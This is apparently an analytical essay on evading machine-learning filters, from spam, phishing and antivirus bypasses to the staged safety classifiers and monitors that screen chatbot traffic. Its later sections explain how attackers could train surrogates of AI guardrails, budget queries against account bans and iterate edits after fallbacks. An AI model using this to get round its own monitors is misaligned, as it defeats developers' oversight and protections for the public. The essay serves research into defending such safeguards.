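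*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first such attack. The attack had to try every combination of active sides, so its running time grew exponentially, and it was tested on at most four hidden neurons. Later, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) avoided this exponential search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* and recovered 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers.

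That number overstates what an outsider could have done at the time. When attacking each layer, Carlini and colleagues assumed they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also calculated the slope of the boundary from the network's weights instead of measuring it through queries, and skipped a sorting step that would have taken weeks. They described the result as a proof of concept and left a complete attack to later work.

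The largest complete attack on trained networks of this kind is much smaller. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only labels to copy networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, or at most 96 hidden neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on real or altered pictures.

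Deeper networks are also harder to copy. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker has to observe it switching off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. This raises doubt about whether the problem is as tractable as Carlini and colleagues had concluded. *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026) still relied on inside information about the network for part of its recovery.

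These attacks are still far from recovering a safety classifier inside a chatbot. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the layout of the network and can submit any list of numbers as input. A chatbot user can submit only text, and even a small language model has millions of parameters arranged in a more complicated way. Training a surrogate is the more realistic threat to such a classifier.

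### What agreement shows about a guardrail

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, reported surrogates that matched more than 92% of the rules of commercial language-model guardrails, for under $85 in query fees. Guardrails here are whatever keeps a system's answers within its developer's policies. The low price suggests that cost alone would not deter someone from trying to imitate such a system.

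The 92% is harder to interpret because it comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine ethical dimensions. It shows that the surrogates had picked up the systems' general outlook, but an attacker needs to know whether a particular wording of a harmful request will pass. Two systems can agree that helping with fraud is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular letter is fraudulent or an ordinary sales letter.

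Even agreement on real requests could hide this. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test requests are clear cases and 50 are close to the boundary. A surrogate that gets all the clear cases right and guesses on the rest will agree with the original on about 975, or 97.5%, but an evader would learn nothing from it about where the boundary runs. Rare flags cause a similar problem. If a classifier flags 5% of requests, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 95% of the time.

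High agreement can also arise without any copying. Jagielski and colleagues used 1.3 million queries to copy an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The copy's fidelity, judged by each model's five best guesses, was 96.24%. A network of the same type, trained on public labels without querying the original, reached 95.11%. Language models learn from overlapping text and their developers ban many of the same things, so two models may give similar answers about values for reasons unrelated to extraction. Extraction is therefore better measured by how much the queries raise agreement above that of a model trained without them.

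It is also unclear which part of a system such a surrogate imitates, since a refusal may come from the main model or from a filter around it. The surrogate may therefore reveal little about the first-stage classifier, but imitating the system's final decision is enough for an attacker who only wants to evade it.

A better test would measure transfer, meaning the share of disguised requests that pass the surrogate and also pass the real system and still get a useful answer. Even a rate of one in ten could matter, because the attacker would need only about ten tries and, with a ban after seven flags, would lose only one or two accounts. The attacker also has to make the queries that train the surrogate, but only once for as long as the original classifier stays the same.

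## The record of spam, phishing and antivirus filters

In laboratory tests, the target classifier stays the same and nobody stops the attacker. People have made money by evading spam, phishing and antivirus filters for more than twenty years, while operators have been free to retrain and patch the filters and add other checks.

### Good words

A naive Bayes spam filter, like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game, adds up a weight for each word in an email:

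weight = ln(share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing it).

Suppose "pills" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate emails. Its weight is ln 40 ≈ 3.69. "Free" appears in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate emails, so its weight is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An email with both words scores 5.08, and a filter with a threshold of 1 flags it. "Meeting" and "attached" each appear in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate emails, so each has a weight of ln(1/8) ≈ −2.08. If the spammer adds both, the score falls to 0.92 and the email passes, with the sales pitch unchanged. (This leaves out a constant for how common spam is overall.)

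By 2004, spammers were already writing "vi@gra" to hide the real word and padding their emails with unrelated words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding it takes to get past a filter. The spammer in this paper wants a list of words that will work on any email, whereas the goal in their work on ACRE learnability was to disguise one email with as few changes as possible. As in the ACRE work, they attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on Hotmail messages.

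To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam email scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that email 1% of the way to passing, and adding a list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

A passive attacker chooses words to add to spam without any contact with the filter. Random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used random words as padding. The most common words in news articles, books, speech and online discussions helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words much more common in such texts than in spam worked far better. With the best list of this kind, the spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

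Those two numbers overstate how well a passive attacker would do, because such an attacker cannot tell which list is best. With the list taken from news articles, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy.

An active attacker can send test emails and see which ones the filter flags, for example by opening an account with the same provider. As in Lowd and Meek's other method, the attacker changes one word at a time until the verdict changes. This produces two almost identical emails, one that the filter only just flags and one that it only just lets through. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the flagged email, and any word that gets it through is a good one. To find the strongest good words, the attacker adds a spammy word to the same email and checks which good words still get it through.

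| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

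The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to probe because it relied heavily on a few words. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so two such words were enough to get the median spam email through. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still weaker than naive Bayes against this attack.

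### What retraining achieved

Lowd and Meek let the spammer pad each email with up to 100 "good words", which the filter associates with legitimate email, stopping as soon as the email got through. With words from the active attack that needed fewer queries, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter 99.8% less. With the strongest words, the filters blocked 87% and 99.9% less. The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often.

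They then padded the spam in 5,000 further emails in the same way and retrained both filters on these emails, giving them extra weight. On new emails with the same kind of padding, both filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack. The largest loss was 0.15%, and in the other cases the filters did slightly better.

This test favoured the defender, because the spammer kept using the old word list after the filter had changed. Real spammers would adapt, as the simulated ones did in Dalvi and colleagues' game. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they assume, "and hope!", that operators can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

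Retraining also needs fresh examples of what the filter missed. Hotmail got them from users who volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. The labels were unreliable, since people make mistakes and disagree about what counts as spam, but volunteers kept supplying them.

### Proofpoint's scores in message headers

Proofpoint's email filter for organisations wrote details of its spam scoring into each message's headers, the technical lines most readers never see. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier and use it to write emails that score well.

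The headers are meant for the organisation that receives the email, but a sender could also see them. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, Proofpoint's filter could score the message and pass it to the organisation's mail server. The server would return it as undeliverable, with the headers still attached.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem as low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company advised customers to have the filter reject mail to nonexistent addresses, so that no server would send the headers back, and said that they could also switch the headers off without affecting detection. It gave several reasons for thinking that a copy would be of limited use:

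- The exposed number was an interim score, which the product didn't use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer scoring system that adapts separately to each recipient.
- The copied classifier handled only spam, and other parts of the product dealt with malware.

Separate scoring for each recipient is the strongest of these points, because a copy trained on scores from one mailbox may predict another mailbox's scores wrongly. Frequent updates are less reassuring by themselves, because antivirus products also update constantly, and the surrogates Yang and colleagues trained agreed with them almost as well after seven months. Proofpoint doesn't say how much its scores change from week to week, or how strongly the interim score affects the final decision.

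### Chrome's phishing filter

Phishing pages imitate the login page of a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. Google's Chrome browser compares each address with a list of known phishing pages, but the list can't include a page that went up an hour ago. So Chrome also runs a small classifier on the page itself. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), when Chrome had over a billion users.

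Chrome's classifier was a first stage. If a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome sent its address to Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly and decide whether to block it. If the page scored less than 0.5, Chrome treated it as legitimate and did not send its address to the servers.

The classifier ran on the user's computer, so attackers could run it on their own. Liang and colleagues used a debugger on the open-source version of Chrome and read the weights of all 2,130 scoring rules from memory. Google had tried to hide what the rules looked for by storing each feature only as a hash, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but infeasible to reverse. Liang and colleagues guessed the features by hashing huge numbers of words, phrases and web addresses from public collections and comparing the results with the stored codes. They identified 815 of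 the 1,009 features, which fully revealed 1,807 rules, or 84.8%.

They tested what they had learned on 100 recent phishing pages. They could get every page past the classifier by adding at most six features that it associated with legitimate pages (2.2 on average). Removing up to five suspicious features also worked on every page.

One page that imitated Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986. Liang and colleagues added six innocent phrases in the same colour as the background, so that visitors couldn't see them, and the score fell to 0.2784. The classifier was a logistic regression, so these scores correspond to sums of weights of 6.57 and −0.95, a drop of about 1.25 per phrase. An attacker could do all of this without querying Google, so limits on queries or accounts would not have helped.

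Liang and colleagues don't report a reply from Google. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, found that Google had since added a neural network to Chrome that looks at a shrunken screenshot of the page. A phishing page now had to get past both classifiers, but the 2016 method still worked against the older one.

The new classifier could also be evaded. Miao and colleagues extracted it from the browser's memory and collected 135 real phishing pages that it recognised. They got all 135 past it by changing pixels in ways that most users would overlook. When they retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it caught the other 85. As with good words, this test covered only attacks made against the classifier before retraining.

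Chrome's protection was still useful six years after the first attack was published. Miao and colleagues cite Google's figure of more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. That figure doesn't separate warnings that came from the classifiers from those that came from the list of known pages.

### Cylance and the video game

Cylance, which BlackBerry owned, sold an antivirus product built around a neural network and marketed it as able to recognise previously unseen malware without the constant updates that other products need. On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass the product in *Cylance, I Kill You!*

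With detailed logging switched on, the product recorded a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. The model was stored in encrypted form on the customer's computer, but Skylight Cyber's researchers didn't have to decrypt it to get scores. They wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, which gave them unlimited private queries.

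The researchers found that the network used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings (runs of readable text) inside a file. They also found a short list of programs that Cylance had marked as safe, presumably after the network had wrongly flagged them. One was a video game, later revealed to be Rocket League. The researchers guessed that Cylance had then retrained the network to classify the game as safe, and that the network might have learned to treat the game's strings as a sign that a file was safe.

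Skylight Cyber copied the strings from the game and appended them to Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool. Its score rose from −852 to +999. Text at the end of a program doesn't affect how it runs, so this is the malware version of a good-word attack. Skylight Cyber then cut the added text to 60 kilobytes and tested it on 384 malicious files. With several copies of the strings attached, 88.54% of the files passed as harmless.

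SecurityWeek reported that Skylight Cyber had published its findings without giving BlackBerry Cylance a chance to prepare a patch. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the technique could get past one of its anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", but was not a universal bypass. The company had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

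The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass worked 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests, well below Skylight Cyber's figure. Neither company was neutral, since Skylight Cyber gained publicity from a high number and Cylance had customers to reassure. The disagreement hardly matters to an attacker, who at 50% would need to try two malicious files on average to find one that works.

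Cylance added tamper checks to the program that reads files, trained the network to detect when a few features dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers to have other systems check files too. In September, seven weeks after publication, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight couldn't verify this.

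### The file router in Gmail

Gmail's attachment scanning is a more recent case and is closer to the routing that AI services use. Gmail can't practically run every malware scanner on every attachment, so it first identifies the file's type and then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a small neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file, helps identify the type. Google adopted it because it was more accurate than the older rules on ordinary files, and reported that 11% more files reached a specialised scanner for malicious documents as a result.

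Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, showed that an attacker can bypass the specialised scanners by fooling Magika, which identifies file types. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the PDF scanner doesn't check it. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones. By changing 13 bytes in places that don't affect how a file works, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common types. With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail, which delivered it.

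Besides the 13 bytes, the complete attack needed a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and it had to fool an older file-identification tool. The team also removed ".pdf" from the file's name, because otherwise Gmail seemed to send the file to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. Without that ending, some recipients' computers might not open the file. Magika was a weak point as the router, but Gmail's simple rules about file names limited the damage.

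Google and the researchers developed a defence together. Keeping a retrained version of Magika secret wasn't enough, because changes to 10 bytes that fooled one version also fooled another 35% of the time, and an attacker who trained more surrogate models could do better. The version Gmail now uses scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, which adds less than a millionth of a second per file. Against this version, an attacker with 512 surrogates had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues note that someone who can query the deployed system often enough may still get through.

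### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all four of these attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals use such methods too. A gradient measures how a classifier's score responds to each small change in its input, and many attacks in the research literature depend on it. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that involved a gradient calculation.

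They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector was in commercial use. In July 2022, some 9,000 samples scored close to the detector's decision boundary and went to human experts. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found disguises that phishers had been using for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages.

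Neither finding suggests that these phishers had located the boundary, but the sample can't rule out more skilled attackers. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and a phisher who knew the boundary would aim for a page that the detector confidently classifies as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove what real attackers do. Later papers add little. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that very few known attackers had used gradients to cause harm, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using them to evade network intrusion detectors.

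Criminals may still probe filters. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry summed up their experience as "Real attackers guess", and someone who keeps sending variations until one gets through is making label-only queries. A knowledgeable attacker may need only a few hundred. In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so a phisher in a hurry might choose to use more queries.

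Attackers probably use mostly simple methods because they take less effort. Calculating gradients requires some expertise and access to the model or a good surrogate. A phisher has no reason to bother if a cropped logo or a fresh domain name gets enough pages through. If this explanation is right, attackers' current habits are a poor guide to what they would do if the simple methods stopped working.

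### Why email filtering stayed useful

Spammers have known since at least 2004 that adding "good" words can help spam get past a filter, yet people still rely on spam filters. One reason is that modern filters consider much more than the text. They also use authentication, which checks whether the owner of a domain authorised the message, and sender reputation, which is a record of how much spam has come from each domain and network address. A spammer can add good words to any number of emails for free, but the words don't improve a sender's bad reputation. To get around that reputation, the spammer has to register new domains and build up a history for them, or break into accounts that already have a good one. Stolen accounts are a persistent problem, but both methods take time or money, and the domains and accounts stop being useful once people report them.

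Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, all of which a spammer has to get past. The early layers are there to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict draws on several layers and doesn't come immediately, a spammer who gets caught can't easily tell why. Chrome in 2016, by contrast, stopped examining a new page if its small classifier gave it a low score.

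Spammers also have to use a word list that gets past the filter millions of times, because a single email earns almost nothing. Some recipients will report the emails, and the operator can retrain the filter on them while the campaign is still running, so an evasion that took 60,000 queries to find may stop working within days.

Nasr and colleagues cite Cisco's report that it blocks 9 million malicious emails an hour. Such totals count only what the filters caught, so they don't measure recall, the share of all malicious emails that were caught. They also rise when attackers send more. Filtering hasn't ended phishing. Miao and colleagues cite a count of 1,270,883 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2022, the most that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had ever recorded.

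An AI service has some of the same advantages. It can keep records on accounts, use several layers and retrain its classifiers. But people who receive spam want the filter to work, so they tell the operator what it missed. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a harmful answer wanted the answer and won't report it, so the developer has to find misses another way, such as by reviewing conversations afterwards. A spam filter that lets through one message in a hundred is only annoying, and a spammer has to keep repeating a successful trick where others can see it. A person seeking dangerous information may need a trick to work only a few times.

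### Which attacks become public

The published record is a biased sample. Researchers who fail to evade a filter seldom publish the result, criminals who succeed have reason to keep quiet, and companies rarely describe attacks that their customers haven't noticed. The published cases show that attackers could evade widely used commercial filters with modest effort, but we can't tell from them what share of filters an attacker could evade or how often criminals have done so.

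Researchers also tend to choose targets that they can study, and these four exposed an unusual amount of information. Proofpoint's filter attached scores to messages, Chrome and Cylance's product put the whole classifier on the attacker's computer, and Google had published Magika's weights. A first-stage classifier that runs only on a company's servers and reveals only a label is harder to attack. The 2021 contest and the label-only attack on 11 antivirus products by Yang and colleagues are closer to that situation than the four famous cases are. The attackers achieved evasion in both, but they had to send their queries to the target, where an operator could have counted them.

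## Developers' figures for AI safeguards that screen in stages

Classifiers that run only on a company's servers are hard for outsiders to assess, so most published figures come from their developers. Anthropic has published the most detail, in Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Constitutional Classifiers++.

### From separate classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked requests with one classifier and replies with another. The developers generated training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic, the two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Each classifier processed only one side of the conversation, so the reply classifier could miss harm that was clear only when the reply was read with the request.

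Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together as the model generates the reply. It held up better in red-teaming but used 50% more compute than the pair.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. It trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and used a model about a third as expensive for the first stage. It set the second stage's threshold so that the stage would, on its own, flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming, without limiting how much ordinary traffic that stage flagged. The first stage ended up flagging about 10% of ordinary traffic.

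In the earlier calculation, this cascade uses 0.43 times the compute of its second stage alone, with 77% of that in the first stage. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its newer second-stage classifier uses a third of the compute of the old one, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for screening in stages. The formula predicts a factor of 1/0.43, or 2.3, so it may leave out some overheads.

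### A linear probe as the first stage

Since most of the cost was now in the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues replaced that model with a linear probe on the activations of the model they were guarding. After each token t, the probe calculates

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of the model's activations at that token, W is a list of learned weights, one per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, like the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied, but its features are activations, which a chatbot user can't set directly.

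The probe takes very little computation. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic also argues that probes are hard to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible, but the company's announcement includes no measurement to support it.

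Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. One was to average its raw scores over 16 tokens before applying σ. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +8, the +8 alone would give a probability of harm of 0.9997, but the average of −2.3 gives 0.09. A single odd token therefore no longer triggers a flag.

The other change deals with replies that start harmlessly and become harmful later. Each training exchange has a single label, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position by e^z, where z is the averaged score, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the last gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe therefore learns mainly from the positions it scores highest in a harmful exchange. The weighting also heavily penalises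 confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

The developers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work they hadn't used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks got a harmful answer past the probe. It did better than the language model previously used as the cascade's first stage, and almost as well as the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than either of them did, though such false positives matter less when a second stage checks the flags.

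### What escalation adds

In the production system, the probe escalates an exchange to a Haiku-based classifier when its score passes a threshold. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Anthropic's paper doesn't give the thresholds, so suppose the probe escalates exchanges that score above −2 and the system refuses those with a final score above 0.

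- If the probe gives −1 and the classifier 3, the final score is −0.55 + 1.35 = 0.80. The system refuses, although the probe alone would have leaned towards harmless.
- If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier has corrected a false alarm.
- If the probe gives −3, the exchange passes immediately. Even if the classifier would have given it 6, for a final score of 1.05, the classifier never sees it.

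Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier often give their highest scores to different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same inputs. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between two external classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. An attack that one scores too low is therefore more likely to get a high score from the other.

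The two classifiers' errors may still be dependent. The correlation covers all the attacks in the test, while an attacker cares about the ones that both classifiers miss. When comparing combined classifiers, the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, on real traffic but without letting it affect the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

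If Anthropic had refused every exchange the probe flagged, there would have been 110 times as many refusals. To cut refusals to 50 without a second stage, it would have had to raise the probe's threshold until only the 50 highest-scoring exchanges were flagged, and any harmful exchange with a middling score would have got through.

The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula for total compute reduces to p × c2, or 0.055, and the total now rises in proportion to the share of traffic escalated. The 0.055 figure is about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

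The table compares the four systems in the paper. Compute is relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is more impressive than the fall in refusals. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. Compared with the newer version of that system in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the production system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The systems ran at different times and guarded different models, so small differences may not mean much. The refusal rates include both correct and mistaken refusals, because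 nobody checked whether every flagged exchange was harmful.

The paper gives no recall figure for the probe at its production threshold, where it escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the probe could be catching nearly all harmful requests or missing many of them. The results on the 7,000 exchanges are reassuring because the production system escalates far more than the 0.1% of traffic escalated in that test, and should therefore miss fewer of those attacks.

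### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage has traditionally screened for topic rather than harm. In the GPT-5 system OpenAI described in August 2025, a fast classifier flags content related to biology. A reasoning model then checks flagged replies against a list of biological threats to determine whether the user may see them. The two stages scan the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

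A topic classifier can identify the subject without judging the user's intent. Someone who presents a weapons question as vaccine research is still asking about biology, so the reasoning model will check the reply. An attacker has to hide the subject to avoid that check, and doing so may make the main model's answer less useful. The drawback is that biology students and doctors also trigger the expensive check.

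OpenAI reported recall and precision for each stage. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that the classifier was right to flag.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Find conversations about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous content among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Multiplying the recalls (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 80%) may not give the share of dangerous requests that the system catches, because the 0.960 is for all biology conversations, and the dangerous ones might be easier or harder to recognise as biology. OpenAI also tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so it would probably do better on plainly worded requests.

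The precision figures don't apply to live traffic either, because precision depends on how common the topic is. For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 conversations are about biology, a classifier with a recall of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 1% correctly flags 4,800 and wrongly flags 950, for a precision of 83%. If only 1,000 are about biology, the same classifier correctly flags 960 and wrongly flags 990, and its precision falls to 49%.

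OpenAI took these figures from its tests of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same monitors, and did not measure them again for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), released with GPT-5.2 in December, described the safety measures as largely unchanged. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a similar pair of stages also covered cybersecurity by April 2026. The card's safeguards section reports red-teaming results but no recall for either stage.

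With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI stated that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A system can block more by catching more attacks or by flagging more widely, so this figure doesn't measure recall. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could interfere with harmless work, and let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the user decides whether to switch.

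OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first stage with two kinds of topic classifier. One kind reads the model's activations, and the other is an updated version of the classifiers in GPT-5.5. Content goes to the reasoning monitor if any classifier flags it, so a conversation doesn't reach the reasoning monitor only if every classifier misses it.

For higher-risk uses, Astra's activation classifiers can also interrupt a reply. When they detect signs that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while another check tests whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model.

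OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's on difficult cases. The test cases included borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators and artificial examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in traffic. OpenAI measured the two stages together, so the results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's figures, which were separate for each stage.

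The card also reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measured both kinds of error. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include the main model's refusals as well as the classifiers' blocks, so they don't show how much the first stage contributed.

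### Fable 5's fallback and safety margin

Anthropic made a similar trade on a larger scale with the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. It later suspended and redeployed Fable 5.

This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the Sonnet 4.5 system flagged for refusal, because a session can contain many requests. If the average session had ten requests, and 5% of sessions had one fallback each, only 0.5% of requests would have triggered one. Fable 5's classifiers also covered much more than the weapons-related content that the Sonnet system screened for. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Those tasks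 don't represent ordinary use, so the 8% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic was most cautious about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. The company calls the extra blocking a safety margin, meaning that the classifier also flags requests that are very likely harmless.

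A wide margin makes evasion harder because an attacker has to change a harmful request more to avoid being flagged. If the boundary ran right next to the harmful requests, changing a few details might be enough, but when the classifier flags nearly all of biology, the request has to stop looking like biology. Stricter thresholds likewise made PDFrate harder to evade in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

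The fallback may be good enough for a patient who asks about a blood test, but the margin seriously limits a biologist who needs Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic advised against using the model for professional biology research.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5.

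The 85% reduction applies only to biology. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by about 42%. The figure also measures convenience rather than safety. Fallbacks can fall because a classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or because its boundary moves closer to the dangerous ones. Anthropic says that the classifier improved, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous side. The company checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), but the announcement doesn't give its recall before and after the change. Even if recall on known harmful requests stayed the same, disguising a new one could have become easier.

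According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models now triggers a fallback too. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so they can flag a request because of something the user didn't type. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again.

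In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus until they switch back. On its help page, Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying Fable 5 again. This is sensible advice for someone whose question was wrongly flagged, but it also works for an attacker, who gets the same feedback after every edit. Anthropic does charge for some blocked requests.

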